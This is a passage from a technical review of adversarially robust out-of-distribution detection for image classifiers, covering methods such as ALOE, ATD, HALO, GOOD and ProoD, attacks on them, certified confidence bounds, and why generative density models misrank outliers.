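A larger radius would cover more of the space, but it conflicts with accuracy. A ball of radius 0.5 around a plain mid-grey image contains every possible image, including all the photographs the network should classify confidently. Hein and colleagues assumed that real images would almost never be the worst point in a ball, which is reasonable at a radius of 0.3 but less so as the radius grows.

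### Replacing noise with photographs

Jiefeng Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to natural outliers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, or ALOE. It takes the outlier exposure loss and replaces every image with the worst version of it in a perturbation ball:

average over known images of [ max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max over δ of −(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k(x′ + δ) ]

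The first term makes the classifier robust, which helps against attackers who want a real photograph rejected. The second trains it against attackers who want an outlier accepted. RATIO, which a later section covers, has the same objective but uses Euclidean distance.

*ATOM* (2020) adds an extra class for outliers and uses outlier mining, which selects the most informative outliers for training. It perturbs some of these to move them closer to the boundary between accepted and rejected images, but does not perturb the known photographs. The paper reports that ATOM beat ACET by a large margin on perturbed natural outliers, and that ACET performed poorly on outliers altered by corruptions such as blur. Mining without perturbations was much less robust to attack.

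Stutz, Hein and Schiele's confidence-calibrated adversarial training perturbs the known photographs and moves the target prediction closer to a uniform distribution over the classes as the perturbation grows. They hoped the network's confidence would stay low for perturbations larger than any used in training. They tested this far from the data with distal adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by starting from noise and maximising the network's confidence within a fixed distance of it, much like Hein's adversarial noise.

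### Attacking the detectors

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) argues that several of these detectors looked robust mainly because the original papers tested them with weak attacks. Some evaluations, including ALOE's, changed each pixel value by only 1/255. Others tried to change the classifier's answer instead of the detector's score. The detector in a defence called OSAD had an AUROC of 81.3% when the photographs were perturbed to change their predicted class, but 54.4% when they were perturbed to change the detector's score.

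Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD directly on each detector's score, with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The known images came from CIFAR-10. The results are average AUROCs over eight sets of outliers, including digits, scenes, birds and flowers.

| Detector | No attack | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 97.5% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, feature distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
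| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 73.5% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Helper-based adversarial training, OpenMax | 82.1% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATD, in the last row, is their own method. PGD used 100 steps against ATD and ATOM but only ten against the others, so stronger attacks might lower the other scores. The four detectors that did best on unaltered images all fell below chance when the outliers were attacked. Even at 4/255, the vision transformer's AUROC fell to 57.1% with feature distance and to 28.0% with plain confidence.

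Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing, which is true when the attacker perturbs both the photographs and the outliers. Perturbing both in effect doubles the perturbation budget, but someone making fooling images only needs to get outliers accepted. When the attacker perturbed only the outliers, several adversarially trained detectors stayed slightly above 50%, the level of random guessing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call attacks on one set more realistic.

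ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, separates detection from classification. A classifier that has already been adversarially trained turns each image into features, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the features of known images from those of outliers. During training, PGD perturbs both the known photographs and a set of real outliers, here pictures of food. A generator also produces outlier features, which need no further perturbation because the generator is itself trained to fool the discriminator.

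Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from its robust features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary classifier, AUROC on attacked outliers fell from 86.2% to 14.7%. With the robust features, ATD still scored 86.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

Robust features also reduce accuracy. ATD's classifier correctly labelled 84.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs that had been slightly altered to attack the detector. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is probably higher, but ordinary networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. ACET avoided this loss because it does not perturb the training photographs.

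### HALO

*HALO* changes what the network learns from a perturbed image. ALOE demands a uniform output at the worst point near an outlier. HALO asks for a uniform output on the unaltered outlier x′ and a similar output nearby:

KL( p(x′), uniform ) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x′), p(x′ + δ) )

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Known photographs get a similar pair of terms, with the correct label in place of the uniform target. They also get a third term, which trains the network on photographs altered twice as far as in the attack, using the labels that an ordinary network assigns at the normal distance. This discourages needlessly wide margins between the classes, which lower clean accuracy.

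The HALO paper compared several methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of outliers and 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | No attack | Outliers attacked | Photographs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 72.3% | 66.1% |
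| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% |

The first row shows that a detector can do well on a fixed set of outliers and still fail when they are perturbed. Outlier exposure was one of the two best detectors on unaltered outliers, but after a perturbation of 3% of the pixel range, it ranked almost every outlier above almost every photograph in confidence.

More surprisingly, TRADES beat ALOE on five of the six sets when the outliers were attacked, even though TRADES is a form of adversarial training for classifiers that uses no outliers. The HALO paper uses a two-dimensional toy example to argue that a network needs training on attacked outliers to resist them. That may be right in principle, but on photographs the form of adversarial training seems to matter at least as much.

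HALO's lead over ATD also depends on the training data. The original ATD used a feature extractor trained on additional images, which this comparison left out. When both methods had extra data, their average AUROCs on attacked outliers were almost the same, at 80.1% for HALO and 79.8% for ATD. ATD's average was raised considerably by its 99.1% on MNIST, however. HALO's lead was clearer when the attack perturbed the photographs.

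There is fairly good evidence that HALO's robustness is real within this perturbation limit. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 40 to 120 changed its AUROC by less than 0.1 points. A 1,000-iteration search that used only output scores was weaker than PGD, but it should have done better if HALO had merely hidden its gradients. Giving more weight to the outliers during training improved detection but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

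### Claims of greater robustness

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports a much higher figure. Its method, AROS, passes features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves its input along a path over time. Training encourages known images and outliers to settle at separate stable points, so that a slightly perturbed input still settles where the original would have. In place of outlier images, AROS uses unlikely points sampled from Gaussians fitted to each class's features.

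Mirzaei and Mathis used CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. They report an AUROC of 80.1% under attack, compared with 37.8% for earlier methods. They attacked both datasets using 1,000 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. HALO scored 48.9% on the same datasets when both were attacked, and only 83.4% with no attack.

The stability theorem doesn't explain such a large gain by itself. It guarantees that an input close enough to a stable point will return to it, but doesn't establish how close the input must be or whether that region contains everything an attacker can reach by changing pixels. Mirzaei and Mathis also tested with AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it, which makes the result more credible. But ALOE and OSAD also looked robust until other researchers attacked them, so a result this far ahead needs independent testing.

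*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests its own form of adversarial training against five attacks and reports the average over these and the case with no attack. Using more attacks is a good idea, but the results shouldn't be averaged, because an attacker would choose the attack that works best. A detector that scores 95% in five conditions and 5% under one attack would still average 80%.

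*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that requires no retraining and so leaves classification accuracy unchanged. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy with an existing detection method, and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree. The reasoning is that scores vary less around known images than around outliers.

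The attacks in that study again defeated standard detectors. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of plain confidence fell to 57.8% when the attacks changed outliers by 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. The energy score did about as badly. At 8/255, ROSS reached 58.8%, compared with 17.9% for the best standard score, but it reached only 44.7% on CIFAR-100.

Even these modest figures are probably too high, because the attack was not adaptive. Stoica and colleagues computed its gradients on the original score, without the noisy copies or the bonus. An attacker can average the original score's gradient over many noisy copies and push the median up directly. ROSS is therefore not inherently resistant to gradient attacks, although they say it is because it computes no gradients itself.

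### Fooling images outside the tests

The 8/255 limit makes sense for adversarial examples, where a larger change might alter what the picture shows. An attacker making fooling images from static has no reason to stay within it, because static can change a great deal and still be static. A perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image at most 1.7 units in Euclidean distance, while two images of uniform noise are typically about 23 units apart. Even within the limit, ATD's AUROC on attacked outliers already falls from 91.9% at 4/255 to 86.2% at 8/255.

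The attacks also started from a limited range of images. In the ATD and HALO comparisons, the outliers were photographs, textures and digits, not static or CPPN patterns. ACET's tests started from noise, but it was mostly generated the same way as in training, and half of the scaled noise images still fooled its SVHN network. Neither line of work tested a long search that could start anywhere and move any distance, as the evolutionary attacks do.

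Results also vary with the known classes. When HALO trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 43.1% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which is worse than chance, and 57.9% on attacked house numbers. When the known images and the outliers were both attacked, no method in that comparison exceeded 50% on CIFAR-100. ATD's own paper reports higher scores on attacked outliers, with 73.9% for CIFAR-100 and 78.1% for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, though the TinyImageNet attack was limited to only 4/255. In the HALO comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, ATD scored 39.7% on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 56.7% on attacked house numbers. The different outlier sets and training data may explain much of the gap.

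## Networks with a proven limit on their confidence

A failed attack can mean that a network is robust or that the attack was too weak. If the best attack tried within a ball around an outlier reaches a confidence of 30%, the worst case there is at least 30%, and a better attack may find a higher value. A certificate puts an upper limit on the worst case. If it proves that no image in the ball gets more than 40%, the worst case lies between 30% and 40%.

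This matters in practice because weak attacks are common. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked existing ATOM and ACET networks. Other researchers had trained these networks to resist changes of 8/255 per pixel value and reported them as almost perfectly robust. Changes of 0.01, about a third as large, reduced ATOM's AUROC to between 8.6% and 40.0% for CIFAR-10, depending on the outliers, and to 15.0% or less for CIFAR-100. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%, but the one for CIFAR-100 fell to 2.1% or less. PGD can stall where such training has flattened a network's confidence, so Meinke and colleagues started from many points and added a search that used only output scores.

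### CCU: mixing the classifier with a density model

The first certificates of low confidence around outliers came from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), trains an ordinary classifier together with two density models, one for the known images and one for outliers. If c_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, and p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the two densities, the combined network gives class k the probability

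p_k(x) = [ c_k(x) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + p_out(x) ]

The predicted probability of each class is nearly the classifier's own where known images are much denser than outliers, and nearly 1/K where outliers are much denser, with K being the number of classes.

The bound follows from the fact that c_k(x) can't exceed 1. Writing r for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x),

p_k(x) ≤ (r + 1/K) / (r + 1)

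This limit holds however overconfident the classifier is. With ten classes, the limit is 91% when r is 9 and 55% when r is 1. It falls to 11% only when the outlier density reaches 89 times the density of known images.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein force every outlier Gaussian to be at least twice as wide as the widest Gaussian for known images. Far from the data, the known-image density therefore falls faster than the outlier density, so r tends to 0 and confidence tends to 1/K. An RBF network has a similar property, but CCU can use any classifier. The certificate covers every input beyond a certain distance from the training data, which can be computed from the Gaussians.

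A rough calculation suggests that the limit on confidence changes abruptly from useless to informative. If each mixture is a single Gaussian with the same centre, and their widths are σ and 2σ, then in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the narrower one is 2^3072 times as high at the centre. The limit is still above 99.9% at a distance of 75.2σ from the centre, but below 11% at 75.5σ. A typical sample from the narrower Gaussian lies 55σ from the centre. The real mixtures have many centres and learned widths, but their protection probably also goes from almost none to almost complete over a short distance.

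The same argument covers a ball of radius R around a chosen input. If the input is at distance d from a centre, every point in the ball is at least d − R from that centre and at most d + R. Using the lower limit for known-image centres and the upper limit for outlier centres in the two densities gives the largest possible r. For each of 200 uniform-noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11%, or 1.1% for CIFAR-100. They then searched the balls for images classified with high confidence, using 500 steps of PGD from each of 50 starting points.

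An attack succeeded if it found an image on which the network's confidence was higher than its median confidence on the test images. Attacks succeeded in every ball against an ordinary network and against outlier exposure, but never against CCU. The balls contained no training or test images, so CCU's guarantee of low confidence did not cover photographs it should recognise.

This comparison favours CCU, since Meinke and Hein chose the balls from CCU's proof. ACET still did well, with attack success rates between 0% and 3.5%. But a version of ACET trained on uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, failed in 64.5% of the balls for CIFAR-10 and 95.5% for SVHN. This is because CCU's distance measure gives less weight to differences in directions where the known images vary a lot, and up to 1,000 times more weight where they vary little. Its balls are therefore long and thin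 in pixel space and overlap little with the cubes in which that version of ACET trained.

CCU increased test error only from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, but from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. It also gave 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test photographs less than 11% confidence, so a threshold at the certified level would reject those photographs too.

### GOOD: bounding confidence layer by layer

CCU's guarantee is much weaker for outliers that resemble the known images. It also gives no useful bound for the usual perturbation balls, where every pixel can change by up to the same amount. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculated how large one of CCU's own balls must be to contain one of these. Even around uniform noise, the ball had to be so large that CCU's bound exceeded the highest confidence on any real test image.

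Their alternative, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation. This method starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. To find the lower bound, it does the reverse.

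Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and let each change by up to 0.1, so that both range from 0.4 to 0.6. A layer has two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has a top of 2(0.6) − 0.4 = 0.8 and a bottom of 2(0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a top of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and a bottom of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 2h₁ − h₂. The gap is at most 2(0.8) − 0.8 = 0.8 and at least 2(0.2) − 1.2 = −0.8. A gap of 0.8 in either direction gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. The unaltered image has a gap of 0 and a confidence of 50%. No allowed change can therefore raise the confidence above 69%.

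The true maximum is lower. Both units are always active here, so the gap is 3x₁ − 3x₂, which never exceeds 0.6, and the highest possible confidence is 65%. The interval method is too cautious because it combines the maximum of h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.6, with the minimum of h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.4. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the bound may become useless.

With K classes, GOOD bounds the gap between every pair of logits. If U_kl is the upper bound on the logit of class k minus that of class l, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most the largest value, over all classes k, of

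1 / ( exp(−U_k1) + … + exp(−U_kK) )

A GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee, even if each pixel value changes by up to 0.01.

Training teaches the network to classify the known images while lowering the bound on a large set of natural outliers. At first the bounds can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so Bitterwolf and colleagues take a logarithm of them and increase the radius gradually. They found that applying the worst-case loss to all outliers, as the variant GOOD₁₀₀ does, worked badly on CIFAR-10. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering, so the network could reduce this loss only by becoming less confident on real photographs too. GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in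 each batch with the lowest bounds, and the ordinary loss to the rest.

GOOD₈₀ loses accuracy because interval bounds need shallow networks. It reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary ResNets reach about 95%. Bitterwolf and colleagues claim almost no loss because GOOD₈₀ matched an ordinary network of the same shallow design. The loss is larger on harder tasks. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the same settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

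GOOD₈₀ also shows how far an attack can fall short of the worst case. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers and changes of up to 0.01, Bitterwolf and colleagues' attack reduced its AUROC to 48.2%, while Meinke and colleagues' later attack on the same pre-trained network reduced it only to 63.9%. The later result alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about 16 points. The certificate guarantees an AUROC of at least about 42%, so the first attack came quite close to the worst case.

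### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues proposed, leaves classification to an ordinary deep network and certifies only a small detector. The detector gives the probability g(x) that an image belongs to the known distribution, and the combined network gives class k the probability

p_k(x) = c_k(x) · g(x) + (1/K) · (1 − g(x))

This is CCU's formula with a trained detector in place of the two densities. Since c_k(x) is at most 1, the confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

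1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · (largest g in the ball)

With ten classes, if the detector's output g stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, confidence there stays below 28%. Interval bounds give an upper limit on g. They have to be computed for only one output, through five layers, whereas GOOD needed a bound for every pair of classes. The mixing never changes which class ranks highest, so the combined network is exactly as accurate as the classifier inside it.

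Training the detector on worst-case outliers makes it too likely to classify real images as outliers, which harms ordinary detection. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the detector's logit, usually 3 for CIFAR-10, before training the classifier. This weakens the guarantee. If the logit's certified maximum in some ball is −3, adding 3 raises the limit on confidence from 14% to 55%.

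ProoD also prevents confidence from growing along rays far from the data. The weights in the detector's last layer are all negative, and the ReLU units feeding it can't go below zero. The proof assumes that at least one of these units keeps growing along the ray, which makes g fall to 0 and every class probability tend to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which the detector stayed confident and found none.

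In the table, the guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC if every outlier gets the highest confidence its certificate allows. For every method except CCU, the radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Method | Known images | Outliers | Radius | Clean accuracy | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCU | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | Set for each image, own metric | 94.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
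| GOOD₁₀₀ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.5% | 96.1% | None |
| GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 41.9% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 76.8% | 80.5% | 23.1% |
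| ProoD | Nine groups of ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ProoD has practically the same accuracy and ordinary detection as outlier exposure, and it adds a guarantee. The guarantee isn't strong, since two of the three ProoD guarantees in the table are below 50%, the level of chance. They are an improvement mainly because attacks reduce outlier exposure's detection score to 6.0% on the same CIFAR-10 test.

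The false-positive rate is more discouraging. With a threshold that accepts 95% of real images, ProoD's certified upper bound on the share of outliers that pass was at least 99.9% in every main test. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% through, so the bound was not merely loose. The threshold has to be low enough to accept photographs that the network is unsure about, and nearly any attacked outlier can reach it. A GOOD₈₀ network trained on a different set of outliers let through only 24.7% to 84.8% under the same attacks, with a clean accuracy of 87.4%, but its certificate could not rule out 100%. A user who wanted protection from ProoD's certificate would therefore have to set a much stricter threshold and reject many real photographs, and clean accuracy does not count those rejections.

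### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds need access to every layer and work best on small networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It scores many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and combines the scores, for instance by taking the median. Changing the image slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one.

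This overlap bounds the new median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the new median can't exceed the score below which a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy copies of the original image fall, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε equals σ, that share is 84%. In practice one estimates this score from a sample, so the bound holds only with high probability. With 25 copies, the highest sampled score is at least the 84% level about 98.7% of the time.

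Kopetzki and others used randomised smoothing to certify outlier detection for networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities. According to Meinke and colleagues, those networks were much worse at detecting outliers than the best detectors, even without an attack.

ROSS, the 2026 framework from Stoica and colleagues, takes the median of 25 noisy scores, but its results are AUROCs under particular attacks, with no certificate. The formula above shows why a useful certificate would be hard to obtain at the settings they tested. ROSS uses noise of 0.1, and changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43. The new median is then bounded only by a score that about one noisy copy in 150,000 exceeds, which a sample of 25 can't estimate. At 8/255, the bound is practically the highest score the detector can give. The bound also doesn't cover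 the bonus that ROSS adds for stable scores.

More noise would strengthen the bound but make outliers harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, with one of the scores that ROSS can build on, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when an attack changed outliers by up to 8/255. Noise of 0.1 gave 84.7% and 54.3%, and noise of 0.25 gave 58.8% and 50.5%. The attack has little effect at 0.25 because the score barely distinguishes outliers from photographs even without an attack.

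The main attacks on ROSS were not adaptive, but Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random copies. At a perturbation size of 4/255, against a version with five copies, it was less effective than the simpler attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. This makes the main figures more likely to be realistic, but it was one test on one dataset. A certificate would not depend on finding the best attack.

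### How much of image space the proofs cover

The balls that GOOD and ProoD certify on CIFAR-10 cover even less of image space than the balls in which ACET trained. GOOD drew its outliers from a set of 50 million images, and balls of radius 0.01 around all 50 million would contain less than one part in 10^5,211 of all possible images.

This figure slightly understates what the method can do, since one can compute an interval bound around any image, including those not used in training. The bounds in the table are all for outliers from other datasets. But someone has to choose the image first, and an attacker can search for a fooling image outside the certified balls. If the search ends at an image with 99% confidence, the bound there will be at least 99%, which is correct but doesn't help the defender.

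CCU's certificate covers far more images. Uniform noise images are random draws from all possible images, and all 200 in Meinke and Hein's test had a certified confidence of 11% or less. This implies, with 95% statistical confidence, that the certificate holds for at least 98.5% of all possible images. However, almost all possible images are static, and an attacker can search the remaining 1.5% or less. Smooth patterns like the CPPN images probably lie closer to the data by CCU's measure, because photographs vary most in their broad areas of light and colour, and CCU gives such differences little weight.

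Tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues show how quickly the protection disappears. After changes of up to 0.01, a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10 still separated uniform noise from photographs perfectly (an AUROC of 100%), but it scored only 23.3% on CIFAR-100 images and 14.8% on house numbers.

GOOD shows a similar pattern on MNIST, where the radius is 0.3. Its guaranteed AUROC is 100% for uniform noise, 99.4% for greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 78.0% for pictures of clothing, but only 3.3% for handwritten letters. GOOD₁₀₀ does have low average confidence on unaltered letters, at 27.1%, compared with 75.0% for ACET and 91.5% for an ordinary network. But it lacks a proof that its confidence stays low after a change of 0.3, which is large enough to alter the shape of a letter considerably.

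ProoD can also be weak on static. Its CIFAR-10 detector, trained on natural photographs as outliers, separated unaltered uniform noise from real images with an AUROC of only 53.8%, hardly better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 detector scored 40.9% on uniform noise and 29.6% on smoothed noise, which means it usually rated noise as more typical than the photographs it was trained to accept. In normal use, the ordinary classifier beside it compensated by giving such images low confidence, but the guarantee has to be proved from the detector alone. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on uniform noise was 35.0% for CIFAR-10 and 12.1% for CIFAR-100, although attacks only reduced the actual AUROC to 94.7% and 87.0%. The guarantee for the ImageNet version was much higher, at 79.7%. A certified detector still has to learn from examples what an outlier looks like, and the proof limits confidence only near images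 it has learned to recognize as outliers.

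## Generative models used as classifiers

CCU combines an ordinary classifier with a separate model of which images are typical. A generative classifier uses its model of the images to choose the label. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such classifiers might be harder to fool.

AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues fooled, is a discriminative model, meaning it learns only p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x. Such a model divides all of image space among its classes, so the region it gives to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence, however strange it looks. A generative model learns p(x, y), the joint distribution of images and labels. Summing over the labels gives p(x), which measures how typical the image is, and a designer could reduce the model's confidence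 when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

### What Bayes' rule discards

A generative classifier usually learns p(x|y), the density of images within each class, and gets its label from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) · p(c)

The denominator is p(x), so dividing by it removes the information that the hypothesis relies on. If cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a density of 10^−10 under the cat model and 10^−12 under the dog model, the classifier answers "cat" with 99% confidence. An image of static with densities of 10^−1000 and 10^−1002 gets the same answer with the same confidence, although its p(x) is lower by a factor of 10^990.

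Generative classifiers can be overconfident even when the class models barely differ, because small differences add up over the pixels. If one of two class models predicts a 784-pixel digit better by 0.01 bits per pixel, it assigns the image 229 times the density, and the classifier's confidence in that class is 99.6%. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same difference per value makes the density 1.8 billion times as high. A generative classifier can therefore resist fooling images only if it also uses p(x) in another way, such as rejecting images with low p(x).

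### An early test on perturbed digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether generative training protects against adversarial examples. They chose a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it classifies digits well without a separate discriminative network on top. It misclassified 0.88% of MNIST test digits, but 97.5% after adversarial changes of 0.25 per pixel. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% after changes of the same size. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself to protect a model, although some other form of generative training might still help.

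This result is good evidence about adversarial examples but very little evidence about fooling images, because every test image was an altered digit. The 97.5% is the share of those digits that were labeled wrongly. It does not show whether p(x) was low for them, which Nguyen's proposal depends on. Goodfellow and colleagues also left the Boltzmann machine out of their tests on Gaussian noise.

### Density models can prefer the wrong images

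The proposal also assumes that p(x) is low for strange images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that it often isn't. Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow model. A flow turns an image x into a code z of the same size through reversible steps, so it can compute the density exactly:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂z/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much the steps stretch or shrink space around x. The results below are in bits per pixel value, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

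| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 1.08 bits per value, which over an image's 3,072 values makes a typical house number about 10^994 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping training early. The effect goes in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

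Plain likelihood separates uniform noise from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, so it would probably also detect most evolved fooling images that look like static. But single-colour images received the highest likelihoods of all. The SPOOF attack changes only a few per cent of a black canvas, so a density model might well assign its images higher likelihood than real photographs.

### Four explanations

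Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to means and variances. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. They therefore sit nearer the middle of the distribution, where a density such as a Gaussian is highest. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, an approximation gives

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (1/2σ²) · (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

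Here σ² is the variance of the code's distribution, the a's depend on the network's weights, and the numbers are the differences in variance for the three colour channels. The right side cannot be negative, so no choice of weights removes the effect. The approximation is crude and assumes equal means, but Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed its prediction that moving every pixel closer to mid-grey makes an image more likely.

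Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed high likelihoods to the simplicity of the images. They measured complexity by how far a lossless compressor such as PNG could shrink an image. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 with every compressor they tried. They also averaged noise over blocks of pixels, and its likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. This fits the first explanation, since averaging also reduces the variance.

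A third explanation is that, in high dimensions, a region of high density can contain very little probability. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the centre is about 10^667 times that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Nalisnick's follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), therefore argues that a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall.

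*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) similarly describes how a model's density can peak sharply around simple images that occupy almost no volume. In one dimension, a density of a million over an interval one billionth wide holds only 0.1% of the probability. The paper's detector accepts an image only if the model assigns it a high likelihood and the density around it also spreads out in many directions.

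### Correcting the likelihood

The typicality explanation leads to a simple score, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) writes as

S(x) = | log p(x) − H |

where H is the average log-likelihood of held-out training data. A detector rejects inputs that are either much less likely or much more likely than usual. The typicality paper itself reports that detection varied drastically between generative models on the same pair of datasets.

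An attacker can also get past this score easily by gradually fading an image of static to flat grey. Under a CIFAR-10 flow, the image's likelihood starts well below that of photographs and ends well above it. A flow's density is continuous, so at some point the likelihood equals H, and the image, which is then faint static, gets a perfect score.

Serrà and colleagues corrected for complexity instead. Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per value, from the model's figure:

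S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than a model trained on photographs does, which suggests that the image is an outlier. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
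| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
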